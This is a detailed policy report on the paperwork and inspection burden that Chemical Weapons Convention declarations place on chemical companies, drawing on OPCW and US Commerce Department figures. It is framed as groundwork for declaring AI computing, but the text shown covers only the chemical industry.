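# The compliance burden of Chemical Weapons Convention declarations on chemical companies, and what it suggests for declaring AI computing

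## What does the Chemical Weapons Convention ask of a chemical company?

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) bans chemical weapons and requires its members to destroy any they hold. It came into force on 29 April 1997 and has 193 member states. Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan are not members. The treaty also created the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), an international body in The Hague with its own inspectors. The United States finished destroying the last declared stockpile in July 2023. Most inspections now take place in civilian industry, which accounted for 200 of the 229 inspections in 2024 (OPCW, 2025).

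The Chemical Weapons Convention covers civilian plants because some ingredients of chemical weapons are ordinary industrial goods. The usual example is ballpoint ink, which sometimes contains thiodiglycol, a solvent also used in textile dyeing. A single chemical step turns thiodiglycol into sulfur mustard, the blistering agent that armies used in the First World War. Banning the solvent would have hurt many businesses with no interest in weapons, but leaving it unregulated would have let any government stockpile a precursor (a chemical from which a weapon can be made) under the pretence of civilian use. The treaty therefore lets companies make, use and sell such chemicals for peaceful purposes, but above certain quantities they must declare what they do, and the larger plants must let inspectors in.

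### The schedules and their thresholds

The treaty lists the chemicals that worry governments most in three schedules. The OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025), a background paper for a United Nations conference, gives the criteria for each. Schedule 1 holds toxic chemicals that states developed or used mainly as weapons and that have little or no peaceful purpose. Schedule 2 chemicals can go into weapons but have some legitimate uses, and industry does not make them in large commercial quantities. Schedule 3 chemicals can also go into weapons, but industry makes them on a large scale.

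The treaty also covers a much broader class of chemicals outside its schedules, the unscheduled discrete organic chemicals (UDOCs). "Organic" here covers nearly every compound of carbon, so the class includes a good part of what the industry produces. The concern is the equipment rather than the products, since a plant that can make complicated organic compounds may also be able to make scheduled chemicals. The OPCW calls plants that make UDOCs "other chemical production facilities". Within the class, compounds that contain phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine (PSF chemicals) get closer attention under the treaty, as these elements occur in many of the classic warfare agents.

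The thresholds below are amounts per calendar year and come from the *Chemical Weapons Convention guidance* that the UK's Department for Energy Security and Net Zero publishes for companies. The time limits and the level of detail come from the treaty's Verification Annex.

| Class | Example | Declare above | Open to routine inspection above | Quantities given as | Longest routine inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
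| Schedule 1 | Sulfur mustard | 100 g produced | 100 g produced | Exact amounts | No fixed limit; an agreement for each facility sets it |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol | 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical (thiodiglycol: 1 tonne) | 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes (thiodiglycol: 10 tonnes) | Exact amounts | 96 hours |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, used in making plastics | 30 tonnes produced | 200 tonnes produced | Ranges | 24 hours |
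| UDOCs | Methanol | 200 tonnes produced in total, or 30 tonnes of one PSF chemical | 200 tonnes produced in total, PSF chemicals included | Ranges, without naming each product | 24 hours |

Schedule 2 has three thresholds because the chemicals it lists vary so much in how dangerous they are. The threshold is 1 kg for the incapacitating agent BZ, 100 kg for two other toxic chemicals, and 1 tonne for the precursors.

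A Schedule 3 producer reports its output as a wide range, such as 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes, so an outsider learns rather little about its business. A Schedule 2 company has to report the actual amount.

The classes also differ in which activities count. For Schedule 2 chemicals, a company must declare what it produces, processes or consumes, so a firm that only buys thiodiglycol and mixes it into ink is covered. For Schedule 3 chemicals, only production counts, so a shampoo maker that buys triethanolamine from a domestic supplier has nothing to declare for using it, whatever the quantity.

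Schedule 1 hardly affects industry. Neither the United States nor the United Kingdom has a commercial plant that makes Schedule 1 chemicals in declarable amounts. Anyone planning one in the United States would have to send the government a detailed technical description at least 200 days before starting production.

### One year at a company

Suppose an American ink manufacturer uses five tonnes of thiodiglycol a year at one plant site. A plant site is one location under one operator, and it is the unit that companies declare and inspectors visit. The manufacturer must file declarations, but it uses less than the ten tonnes at which routine inspection becomes possible.

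The company first has to work out whether the rules cover it. For Schedule 2 chemicals, a site must declare if it passed the threshold in any of the three previous calendar years, according to the US Department of Commerce's *Supporting Statement for Chemical Weapons Convention Declaration and Report Handbook and Forms* (2025), the paper in which the department justifies its forms to the White House budget office. If last year's amount fell below the threshold, the company enters a zero so that the OPCW can see the trend. Producers of Schedule 3 chemicals and UDOCs look only at the year just ended.

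A scheduled chemical counts even if it forms partway through a process and then reacts into something else, unless it exists so briefly that nobody could isolate it even by rebuilding the plant. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2006), the Commerce Department office that runs the American system, put this test in its regulations and promised written answers within ten working days to companies' questions about particular chemicals.

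Next, the ink maker declares its past activity, stating how much thiodiglycol it consumed along with details such as storage and transfers within the country. It cannot simply copy these numbers from its environmental filings because, according to the *Supporting Statement*, American environmental rules leave out some of the chemicals, apply to manufacturers but not to processors or consumers, and set later deadlines. UDOC producers, who file most of the declarations, have the fewest forms to fill in, and a site where nothing has changed since the previous year can send a one-form certificate instead.

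Companies must report imports and exports separately, including trading companies that never make or use the chemicals. Reports for Schedules 2 and 3 are due after the end of the year. For Schedule 1, an American company must give notice 45 days before it ships or receives any amount. The notice period is shorter for tiny medical quantities of saxitoxin, a shellfish poison that laboratories use in diagnostic kits.

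Declared figures agree least on trade. The OPCW compares what the sending and receiving states declare, and in the returns for 2023 it found discrepancies in 567 (70 per cent) of the 807 transfers of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals that were large enough to need declaring. A cargo that leaves one country in December and reaches another in January is enough to cause a mismatch, so this figure should not be read as a measure of company carelessness.

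In the autumn, companies that expect to exceed the thresholds for scheduled chemicals in the coming year declare their plans, and they must file again if those plans later grow in certain ways. UDOC producers don't have to file a forecast. A US site whose UDOC production will stay at or below 200 tonnes for 2026 can file an optional form saying so with the Bureau of Industry and Security's Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) desk by 14 December. Filing it avoids a possible inspection in the first three months of 2027.

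US regulations require a company to keep the documents supporting each declaration for five years, so that an inspector or official can trace a declared figure back to production logs or invoices.

### From the company to The Hague

Companies send their declarations to their own government rather than to the OPCW, because the treaty binds states. Each state has a national authority, a government office that collects the declarations and is responsible for them internationally. In the United States, a company submits its declaration to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, on paper or through a web system. The bureau checks it for completeness and accuracy, then compiles the declarations for the State Department, which is the national authority and sends them to the OPCW.

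The process in Britain has one step fewer. Companies enter their data in an online database run by the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, which sends the national declaration over the OPCW's secure exchange system. The department deals with about 350 organisations a year, according to its *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026). That is more than the treaty thresholds alone would produce, because states must also declare national totals for scheduled chemicals, and Britain compiles its totals by asking companies about any quantity of a Schedule 2 or 3 chemical. How much a company has to report therefore depends partly on its government.

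The treaty sets deadlines for governments, and companies have to file earlier so that governments have time to compile their declarations. According to the OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026), governments must declare past activity within 90 days of the end of the year, by 31 March. They must declare plans for Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals at least 60 days before the new year begins, in practice by 1 November, and plans for Schedule 1 chemicals at least 90 days before. Some governments file late. By 31 March 2025, 76 states had submitted their declarations for 2024, and 25 more did so in the following twelve months. By 31 March 2026, 72 states had submitted theirs for 2025, including six that reported having nothing to declare. The United States and the United Kingdom were on time in both years.

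### How many sites, and how many inspections

The newest worldwide count, for 31 December 2024, was 5,502 industrial facilities declared to the OPCW, in 80 states. Of these, 5,072 were large enough for routine inspection. The inspection figures for 2025 come from the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026).

| Class | Declared, end of 2024 | Open to inspection | Inspections in 2024 | Inspections in 2025 |
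|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 28 | 11 | 11 |
| Schedule 2 | 457 | 229 | 42 | 49 |
| Schedule 3 | 400 | 374 | 10 | 10 |
| UDOCs | 4,617 | 4,441 | 137 | 130 |
| Total | 5,502 | 5,072 | 200 | 200 |

These are official counts. A large complex that makes both Schedule 3 chemicals and UDOCs may appear in two rows, but the proportions are still clear enough. About 84 per cent of the declared facilities are listed for UDOCs, the class with the least paperwork. Only half of the Schedule 2 sites are big enough to inspect, so many are in the same position as the imaginary ink maker.

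Inspectors rarely visit most plants. At the 2024 rate, they would reach the average Schedule 2 site every five or six years and the average UDOC site about once in 32 years. The interval can differ for individual sites, because the OPCW selects Schedule 3 and UDOC sites partly at random and gives less weight to a mixed site that it has already visited under another heading. Inspections come at short notice. India's National Authority CWC tells its companies that the OPCW gives at least 48 hours' notice for a Schedule 2 site and 120 hours for Schedule 3 and UDOC sites.

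Before the pandemic, the OPCW carried out 241 industry inspections a year from 2015 to 2019. The number fell to 82 in 2020 and 80 in 2021, and has risen since. The OPCW plans 210 inspections for 2026 and 241 for 2027, although the Director-General told member states in March 2026 that poor security and rising travel costs might keep it from completing the 2026 programme. By its own count, the OPCW carried out 4,891 industry inspections from 1997 to August 2025.

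Inspectors mostly find incomplete paperwork. In 108 of the 200 inspections in 2024, they recommended that the declaration include further information, and in 11 they left an issue for follow-up. Mistakes in declarations led to three more trips to UDOC plants that did not qualify for inspection.

### Who pays for what

The OPCW pays for its inspectors and their travel with money from governments. Under its budget for 2026 and 2027 (OPCW, 2025), member states owe about €80 million in regular contributions for 2026, and €33.2 million of that year's spending goes to verification. The €33.2 million also covers weapons-related work, so dividing it by the 210 planned industry inspections would greatly overstate the cost of each one. States with weapons or former weapons factories to verify reimburse the OPCW for that work, an estimated €248,000 in 2026. The budget contains no such charge for industry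 inspections and no fee from companies. Under the Verification Annex, the OPCW also repays the host government for the inspectors' meals and lodging.

Governments pay for their national authorities and for the officials who accompany each inspection. In the United States, the Commerce Department leads and escorts every inspection of a private plant, and it also sends staff beforehand to help sites prepare. Companies could not take over some of this work, because only federal employees may obtain a warrant or negotiate a facility's standing inspection agreement with the OPCW.

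The company bears the costs that arise on its own premises: staff time spent on forms and on guiding inspectors, any legal advice, and lost output if it chooses to halt production during a visit. The US government publishes an estimate of the time it expects companies to spend on the forms, measured in "burden hours". It asks each inspected plant to report its total costs to the Bureau of Industry and Security within 90 days, if possible with separate figures for personnel, records and shutdowns.

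## How much staff time does a declaration take?

The US government estimates that a typical filing takes an American company a little over five hours. The Paperwork Reduction Act of 1995 requires federal agencies to estimate how much of the public's time their forms take, invite comments on the estimate and get the White House budget office's approval to keep using the forms. Approval lasts about three years, so the Commerce Department has repeatedly published estimates for the chemical declarations since 1998. The recent estimates multiply real counts of filings by hours per form from a small test before the programme began.

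### The 2025 estimate

The counts and hours below come from the 2025 *Supporting Statement for Chemical Weapons Convention Declaration and Report Handbook and Forms*. The last column gives the cost of one filing at $56.52 an hour, the rate the department uses for company time.

| Filing | Hours each | Number | Total hours | Cost of one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 10.6 | 2 | 21 | $599 |
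| Schedule 2 | 11.9 | 64 | 762 | $673 |
| Schedule 3 | 2.5 | 86 | 215 | $141 |
| UDOC | 5.3 | 363 | 1,924 | $300 |
| UDOC "No Changes" | 5.1 | 129 | 658 | $288 |
| UDOC "Change in Inspection Status" | 5.1 | 6 | 31 | $288 |
| Advance notice of Schedule 1 trade | 0.17 | 4 | 2 (rounded up) | $10 |
| Reply to a follow-up question from the department | 1.7 | 50 (estimated) | 85 | $96 |
| Total | | 704 | 3,698 | |

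At the department's rate, the 3,698 hours cost about $209,000 for the whole country. Excluding the 50 follow-up questions, companies made 654 filings, so the average cost was about $320 per filing. UDOC producers made three quarters of the filings and accounted for 71 per cent of the hours. Schedule 2 companies made a tenth of the filings but accounted for a fifth of the hours, because their form is long.

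One company can account for several filings, because a site that handles chemicals in two classes files under both, and the counts include corrections and trade reports. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025), the public notice for the same estimate, lists 725 "respondents", but that number is the total of the 654 filings, 50 follow-up questions and 21 inspections.

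Suppose a company has five plant sites. One uses a Schedule 2 chemical, one makes a Schedule 3 chemical, and three make UDOCs and have nothing new to report. One filing for each site takes

11.9 + 2.5 + (3 × 5.1) = 29.7 hours a year,

which costs about $1,680. However, this leaves out the autumn declarations of plans for the Schedule 2 and 3 sites. The department's *Paperwork Reduction Act Analysis* (2016) counts those declarations as separate filings at the same number of hours. With them, the company needs 44.1 hours, or a little more than one person's working week.

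### Where the hours per form come from

Nine companies tested the forms before the programme began. The 5.3-hour figure for a UDOC declaration comes from four respondents, and the 2.5-hour figure for Schedule 3 from two. The test was probably finished by April 1997, when a Commerce official told the Senate that the department had field-tested its forms.

The department extrapolated the hours for Schedules 1 and 2 from the 5.3 hours for UDOCs. It divided 5.3 hours by four pages to get 1.325 hours a page, then multiplied that by the number of pages in the other forms. The eight pages for Schedule 1 gave 10.6 hours, and the 11.9 hours for Schedule 2 correspond to nine pages.

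This method assumes that every page takes equally long, which is doubtful. The exact amounts on a Schedule 2 form probably take longer to work out than the ranges on a UDOC form. The page count is uncertain too, because the *Supporting Statement* treats the UDOC declaration as four pages in one note and three in another. Using three pages instead of four would raise the Schedule 2 figure to about 15.9 hours and the national total by about 260 hours, or 7 per cent.

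Schedule 3 producers reportedly need less than half the time that UDOC producers do, which seems strange because Schedule 3 producers have to name their chemicals and state what they are for. Perhaps tracking one chemical is easier than adding up the output of a whole plant. The difference could also be due to which companies took part, since one figure is based on two respondents and the other on four.

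The department has used the same hours per form in every version of its estimate since at least 2007. In that time it has introduced web filing, which it says has considerably reduced the burden, and companies have had many years of practice. The estimate may well be too high for an experienced filer. The department expects its totals to vary by 10 to 20 per cent, but that margin covers changes in the number of filings and inspections, not errors in the hours.

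The hourly rate of $56.52 is also rough. It is the salary of a federal employee at grade GS-13, step 1, the grade the department uses for its own staff on the programme. It leaves out benefits, office costs and any fees for lawyers or consultants. In 2016 the department added 20 per cent for overhead to the cost of company time, but the 2025 version adds it only for government staff. Restoring it for companies would raise the bill from $209,000 to about $251,000. Even at $150 an hour, a rate chosen here only to test the result, the country's declarations would cost about $555,000, or roughly $850 a filing.

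The public notice for 2025 lists the annual cost to the public as zero, but that figure excludes the value of staff time. In earlier years, the figure covered the cost of storing records, which the department calculated by allowing 1.5 square feet of Washington office space for each filing. That came to $65,340 in 2016. The department has since stopped counting storage because companies keep their records electronically.

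The bureau received no comments when it asked for views on the 2025 estimate, and it received none in 2009 or 2016. The lack of comments is only weak evidence that the estimated hours are right, because a company that spends five hours a year on a form has little reason to write to the government about it.

### The work behind the form

The "No Changes" form gives the best clue to what companies spend their time on. The bureau introduced this one-page certificate for unchanged UDOC sites in 2006, and the department says it saves 0.2 hours (12 minutes).

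The 2007 version of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supporting Statement* explains how the bureau arrived at this number. A proficient typist needed 0.3 hours to type the full declaration and 0.1 hours to type the certificate. The bureau subtracted the 0.2-hour difference from 5.3 hours and made no other reduction, reasoning that a site must collect the same supporting documents either way.

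On these figures, gathering the data for a UDOC declaration takes five hours, or 94 per cent of the time, and typing it in takes 18 minutes. Shortening a form therefore saves very little time if the company still has to look up the same facts. The 129 sites that sent the certificate in the 2025 count saved only about 26 hours in total.

The 94 per cent figure is partly an assumption, because the bureau timed the typing but not the search. A site whose output is well within one of the wide UDOC ranges could perhaps confirm that in much less than five hours, so the certificate may save more time than the department thinks.

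Gathering data mostly means working through records that a company already has. For Schedule 2 chemicals, these include batch records, purchases, stock adjustments and transfers to other sites. When the bureau was preparing its 2007 amendment, it asked nine Schedule 2 facilities about such records. The five that answered all kept them already, either for their declarations or for internal reasons. But according to the 2016 analysis, records kept for other purposes are not normally in a format that suits the declarations, so someone has to find the right figures and convert them.

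The Bureau of Export Administration's (now the Bureau of Industry and Security) *Final Regulatory Flexibility Analysis* (1999) calls for that person to be a chemist or chemical engineer who knows where the records are. The bureau expected most sites to have such a person already, so the analysis includes nothing for hiring one.

Kevin Kearns had warned about this work before the Senate approved the treaty. Kearns was president of the US Business and Industrial Council, which represented mid-sized, mostly family-owned companies and opposed the treaty. In *Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997), the record of a Senate Foreign Relations Committee hearing that April, Kearns accepts that filling in the form might take only 2.5 hours but objects that finding the information could take hundreds. A manufacturer would have to work out whether it used any of the chemicals, including those already present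 in materials it bought. Kearns argued that companies would not rush this work because they could be fined up to $50,000.

William Reinsch, the Commerce official responsible for the forms, brought the UDOC declaration to the same hearing to show how simple it was. The first page was for the company's name and address, the second was for the plant's location and a contact, and the third, which was only half full, had a box for the level of production.

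Kearns was right about where the work lies, and the department's own figures support this. The "hundreds of hours" are much less convincing, because they were an opponent's forecast and Kearns offered no measurements for them. Ralph Johnson of Dixie Chemical, a Texas company with about 200 employees that expected to declare UDOCs, told the committee that the declaration would take some additional time but was "not unduly burdensome". Johnson did not advocate for the treaty's verification system, and most of the testimony was about the cost and risks of inspections. But this was also a forecast, and it came from a company that knew it would have to declare, while Kearns was also thinking of manufacturers that did not know whether the rules covered them.

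The official hours leave out some of those manufacturers. A company that checks its products and finds nothing to declare files no form, so it is not counted. A company that files a declaration by mistake is not counted either, because the department excludes forms that it returns as unnecessary.

Checking whether the treaty covers a company's products can take real work. In its *Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations*, the Bureau of Export Administration gave what it called a conservative estimate of 25,000 or more covered chemicals and decided that a complete list was impractical. A company may therefore need a chemist to compare its products with the treaty's definitions, or it can ask the bureau for a ruling.

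The department gives no estimate of this time. If 1,000 companies each spent two hours a year checking, that would add 2,000 hours, more than half the official total for declarations. These figures are only illustrative, and a company whose products stay the same would hardly need to repeat the full check every year. Companies probably did much of this checking in the first years of the programme.

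### The totals since 1998

The estimated time for declarations fell by about two thirds between 1998 and 2025. The published total rose from 11,301 hours to 15,815 over the same period because the 2025 figure also includes 12,117 hours for inspections, whereas the first totals covered declarations alone.

The Bureau of Export Administration's *U.S. Industry Reporting Requirements for Compliance With the Chemical Weapons Treaty* (1998) forecast that 2,199 respondents would spend five hours each, too few to include inspections. The 1999 analysis estimated that about 2,000 companies would spend 11,656 hours in the first year. At $27 an hour plus 20 per cent overhead, that time would cost $377,654. The analysis estimated the cost of inspections separately.

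The 1999 figure was probably too low for the number of companies it assumed. It works out at less than six hours per company, even though the first package of forms combined an initial declaration with annual declarations for 1997, 1998 and 1999. The bureau also expected far more companies to file than eventually did.

Later estimates use actual filings. The table includes figures from two versions of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supporting Statement*, one based on filings from 2009 and the other on filings from 2012.

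| Estimate | Total hours | Includes inspections? | Hours for declarations | Filings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 11,301 | No | 11,301 | 2,199 respondents (forecast) |
| 1999, first year | 11,656 | No | 11,656 | About 2,000 companies (forecast) |
| 2007 | 10,842 | Yes | 4,502 (its rows add up to 3,931) | 728 |
| Using 2009 filings | 16,047 | Yes | 3,930 | 745 |
| Using 2012 filings | 14,813 | Yes | 3,850 | 710 |
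| 2016 | 12,114 | Yes | 4,036 | 742 |
| 2019 | 14,813 | Yes | 3,850 (repeated from 2012) | No new count |
| 2025 | 15,815 | Yes | 3,698 | 654 |

Since 2009 the total has varied mainly with the number of inspections. The time for declarations has stayed close to 4,000 hours, as expected when the hours per form never change. Between the 2009 and 2025 counts, filings fell by 12 per cent but declaration hours fell by only 6 per cent. The hours fell less because companies sent fewer UDOC and Schedule 3 filings, while the longer Schedule 2 filings rose from 44 to 64.

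The totals in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Submission for OMB Review; Comment Request* (2019) are not evidence of what companies were doing in 2019. The notice lists 779 respondents and 14,813 hours, exactly the figures that the bureau had calculated from 2012 data, even though the 2016 analysis had already replaced them with 806 responses and 12,114 hours.

The Federal Register's *Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) Declaration and Report Forms* (2006) gives the other, a total of 20,608 hours for 929 respondents. The budget office approved a renewal five months later, and the 2007 statement gives the existing total as 10,811 hours. Neither document explains why the total almost halved, so the table omits the higher figure.

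### What it costs the government to process the forms

For 2025, the department estimates that processing the declarations costs it $424,221, about twice the $209,000 it estimates companies spend preparing them. Its cost covers three full-time employees, with overhead, and $1,000 of printing. The department also spends more hours than companies do, 6,240 compared with 3,698, although its staff also archive the data and support the software.

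In 2016 the same work cost $1,210,054, with six federal employees, two contractors and $100,000 of equipment. The 2025 estimate has half as many employees and lists no contractors or equipment. Filings fell by 12 per cent over the same period, so a smaller workload explains little of the difference. Neither figure includes the State Department's work to coordinate the national declaration. The Commerce Department said in 2016 that it did not know the cost of that work.

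## What does an inspection cost the plant that receives it?

American plants that have hosted inspectors report spending an average of $11,928 per visit, about 40 times the cost of an ordinary UDOC declaration at the Commerce Department's rates. The department published that average in 2025, in a document that also assumes each visit takes 577 hours of company time. At the department's hourly rate, that much time would cost nearly three times what the plants reported. The 577-hour figure comes from two rehearsals in the 1990s.

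### From notice to final report

Suppose the ink manufacturer grows and uses twelve tonnes of thiodiglycol a year instead of five. It has passed the ten-tonne threshold, so the OPCW can select it for a routine inspection. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *CWC Industry Inspection Preparation Handbook*, the State Department then sends the company written notice that inspectors are coming. At the same time, the Bureau asks whether the company consents and whether it wants help preparing.

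A 1999 Bureau of Export Administration rule gives the company four hours to consent to the inspection. If it refuses, the government seeks a warrant, so refusing would probably add legal costs without keeping the inspectors out.

A Schedule 2 plant may get only 48 hours' notice, so a few people have to do a lot of work quickly. They check the declared figures against the underlying records, prepare a briefing about the site and pick out anything that could reveal trade secrets. If the company asked for help, the government escorts, known as the "host team", arrive early to provide it.

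Inspectors can ask for more than the records behind the last declaration. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Amendment to Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) Regulations and Handbook and Forms* requires the ink maker to document how thiodiglycol entered, moved around and left the site. The records must run from the start of the previous calendar year to the day of the visit, including months that no declaration covers yet. The bureau expected this to cost companies nothing extra because they had been showing inspectors such records since 2000. That may be true of keeping the records, but staff still have to find them within two days.

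A company representative opens the visit with a briefing, which can take up to three hours. The 96-hour limit for a Schedule 2 plant starts only afterwards. The inspectors tour the site and then look closely at the plant itself, from where thiodiglycol arrives to where waste leaves. They read production logs, stock records and delivery papers. They are checking that the declared amounts are right, that none of the chemical has gone to a banned use and that the site makes no Schedule 1 chemicals.

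Inspectors may also take samples for chemical analysis, though this seems to be rare in American industry. The Bureau of Industry and Security hosted 19 inspections in fiscal 2012 and reported sampling in one, at a Schedule 2 plant.

Inspections can run outside office hours. The Bureau of Export Administration declined to limit them to normal business hours because 96 hours of inspection would then take twelve eight-hour days, which it thought would cost companies more than evening work. In practice, a Schedule 2 inspection may last four or five days, and a UDOC inspection typically lasts two.

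At the end, the inspectors draft their preliminary findings. The host team and the plant's staff check the draft for mistakes, and the leaders of the inspection and host teams sign it. There is no pass or fail grade. The OPCW issues its final report about two weeks after the inspectors return to The Hague, and the company has 90 days from the inspection to report what it spent.

Each of these stages takes staff time, while legal fees arise mostly before and during the visit. Inspectors must not hamper or delay a plant's operations, so the plant loses output mainly if the company decides it is safer to stop production.

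### The estimate from two rehearsals

The first official figure predates any real inspection in American industry. In the Bureau of Export Administration's *Assessment of the Costs and Benefits of BXA Regulation* (1999), the cost to a plant is $54,172 and the time is 576.33 hours. Both are averages from two mock inspections, one at a Schedule 1 facility and one at a Schedule 2 facility, and the hours include writing the cost report. The bureau expected about 40 inspections a year, so it forecast an annual cost to industry of

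40 × $54,172 = $2,166,880.

An average of two visits does not show how much costs vary between plants. The hours also account for only part of the cost. At the $27 an hour plus 20 per cent overhead that the bureau used for declarations, 576 hours cost about $18,700, roughly a third of $54,172. The rest might be legal fees, better-paid staff or lost output, but the assessment does not itemise it.

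The forecast of 40 inspections a year was much too high. The Bureau of Industry and Security hosted the first inspection in May 2000 and had hosted 67 by February 2006, or about 12 a year.

### The first seven companies

The General Accounting Office, the auditing arm of Congress, collected the first costs from real inspections. A House subcommittee asked for them because drug companies feared that a planned inspection system for biological weapons would be expensive. *Experience of U.S. Industry With Chemical Weapons Convention Inspections* (Brock 2000), the office's testimony to the subcommittee, reports that the first seven companies put their costs at between $6,000 and $107,000.

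The companies supplied these figures, and the office could not audit them. Some of the eighteenfold gap between the lowest and the highest arose because companies counted different things, since the Commerce Department had given them no detailed guidance on what to include. One company included everything it had spent on complying with the regulations, including its first declaration and a briefing for executives at headquarters. Another added the cost of a practice inspection held before any notice arrived. Others counted only the period between the government's notice and the inspectors' departure.

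The companies also calculated their costs differently. All of them counted labour, but some used actual wages and others a standard rate, and one left out employee benefits. Two companies counted only labour and travel, while others included conference rooms, photocopiers and delivery services. Two set up a separate accounting code to track the costs, but another thought this would be a needless expense for something so rare.

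Some of the gap in costs came from real differences between the inspections. A site that handles several covered chemicals may have more to prepare than a site with one. Two companies hired outside lawyers, while the others used their own. One trained the employees who might meet the inspectors. One suspended operations for safety reasons and included an estimate of the lost business in its costs.

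The 1999 figure of $54,172 is near the middle of this range, so it was a reasonable guess for a first inspection at this kind of site. Every U.S. plant the OPCW had inspected by then made or used Schedule 1 or Schedule 2 chemicals, which bring the strictest inspections. Brock warned the subcommittee that these costs might not represent the whole industry and would probably be lower at Schedule 3 and UDOC plants.

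### What plants have reported since

Section 309 of the 1998 act that put the treaty into American law requires the President to report to Congress every year on the inspections. Each report must give the number of inspections, the government's cost for each one and the total cost to industry.

The industry total depends on the cost reports that plants send in. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Report of inspection-related costs*, a company reports its costs in a letter on its own letterhead. Only the total is mandatory, and if a company gives nothing else, readers can't tell what that total includes.

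The Commerce Department repeats averages from the reports to Congress in its paperwork statements, but does not list the cost of each inspection or give separate averages for Schedule 2 and UDOC plants. The table below shows the averages from these statements, with the 1999 estimate in the first row for comparison.

| Period | Evidence for the plant's cost | Inspections | Plant's average cost | At 2025 pay rates | Government's average cost |
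|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | Official estimate from two mock inspections | 40 (forecast) | $54,172 | $113,400 | $110,240 (also from mock inspections) |
| Fiscal 2009 | Company reports | 21 | $9,743 | $14,300 | $24,118 |
| Fiscal 2012 | Company reports | 19 | $8,514 | $11,300 | $20,625 |
| Fiscal 2015 | Company reports | 14 | $7,218 | $9,400 | $15,686 |
| Fiscal 2018 | Company reports | 21 | $7,017 | $8,300 | $18,343 |
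| Published in 2025 | Company reports | 21 | $11,928 | $11,928 | $24,731 |

The fifth column adjusts for inflation with the federal pay rate that the department uses for company time. The rate rose from $27 an hour in 1999 to $56.52 in 2025, so the 1999 estimate becomes

$54,172 × 56.52 ÷ 27 = about $113,400.

Adjusting the cost for pay growth is sensible because most of the cost is staff time. Consumer prices also nearly doubled over the period, so adjusting for them instead would give a similar result.

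In 2025 dollars, the reported averages since 2009 all lie between about $8,000 and $14,500. The average could have risen from $7,017 to $11,928 without inspections becoming harder on the typical plant, because a single expensive visit can noticeably raise an average of about 20. If one of the 21 plants had spent $107,000, the most that any of the first seven companies reported, that alone would have raised the average by almost $4,800, nearly the whole increase. The mix of plants may also have changed, since no Schedule 3 sites were inspected in fiscal 2018.

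The total for 2025 is less certain than the average. The *Supporting Statement for Chemical Weapons Convention Declaration and Report Handbook and Forms* gives a total of $250,488, which is 21 times $11,928. But 21 is also the number of inspections in fiscal 2018, and all the filing counts in the 2025 document match those the Bureau of Industry and Security published for 2018. Eight identical counts are very unlikely to be a coincidence. The department seems to have updated the cost averages but reused the 2018 counts.

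### The 577 hours

The *Supporting Statement* multiplies its 21 inspections by 577 hours each to get 12,117 hours. At $56.52 an hour, one inspection would cost a plant

577 × $56.52 = about $32,600,

or 2.7 times the $11,928 that plants reported. For all 21 inspections, the hours imply a bill of about $685,000, compared with the reported $250,488.

Both figures could be right only if an hour of company time cost less than $21 and the company spent nothing on lawyers or travel and lost no output. That is hard to believe for work that involves chemists and managers.

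The 577 hours must come from the mock inspections at a Schedule 1 and a Schedule 2 facility, which is the origin given in a footnote to the document, although the main text describes the data as an average of the hours that industry reported. The number is the 1999 figure of 576.33 rounded up, and the department has used that figure in every estimate since. The 6,340 inspection hours in the 2007 estimate, for example, are 11 inspections at 576.33 hours each. An average of company reports would have changed over the years, as the dollar figures did.

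The department may have kept the old number simply because it has nothing newer. Its regulation asks plants for their costs, not their hours.

The reported $11,928 deserves much more weight than the 577 hours. It comes from plants that had been through a real inspection, including the UDOC sites that now make up most of the system. The 577 hours come from two rehearsals before the programme began, one of them at a Schedule 1 facility, a type of site that no longer exists in American commercial industry above the declaration threshold.

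The size of the numbers supports the same conclusion. At the department's rate, $11,928 covers 211 hours of work, or about one working week for five people, while 577 hours is a working week for more than fourteen. A large Schedule 2 site might need 577 hours for its first inspection, but that seems far too many for a two-day visit to a UDOC plant.

The reported average is unaudited, and companies still decide what to count. They probably leave out some of the hours of salaried staff, who are paid the same whether or not inspectors come. The department acknowledges indirect costs that it cannot quantify, such as profitable work that employees would otherwise have done. But even if plants left out half of what they spent, the true average would be about $24,000, still well below $32,600. Costs also vary between plants, and the ink maker should expect to pay more than the $11,928 average because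 a Schedule 2 visit lasts at least twice as long as a UDOC visit.

The old figure of 577 hours per inspection inflates the official burden of the whole programme, because inspections account for 77 per cent of the hours in the 2025 estimate. If the department used 211 hours instead, inspections would take about 4,430 hours and the total would fall to about 8,130, roughly half the published figure.

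The Federal Register notice for the 2025 estimate lists a time per response of between 10 minutes and 12 hours. Even if all 725 responses took 12 hours, they would add up to only 8,700 hours, but the notice lists a total of 15,815. The total is higher because it includes inspections as well as forms, while the time per response covers only the forms.

### Why the cost fell

In 2025 dollars, the cost of an inspection to the plant fell by 89 per cent, from about $113,400 in the 1999 estimate to $11,928 in the latest reports. Before adjusting for inflation, it fell by 78 per cent. Part of the reason is that the OPCW now inspects different plants. The 1999 estimate was for Schedule 1 and Schedule 2 sites, while the later averages include many shorter visits to UDOC plants.

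A rough calculation puts an upper limit on this effect. Suppose that every inspection in 1999 would have lasted five days, that every inspection now lasts two, and that a plant's costs rise in proportion to the days. The change in plants would have cut the cost from $113,400 to about $45,400, which is two thirds of the total fall in cost. Using the treaty's time limits of 96 and 24 hours instead gives about $28,400, or five sixths of the fall. Plants now report less than half of that lower figure.

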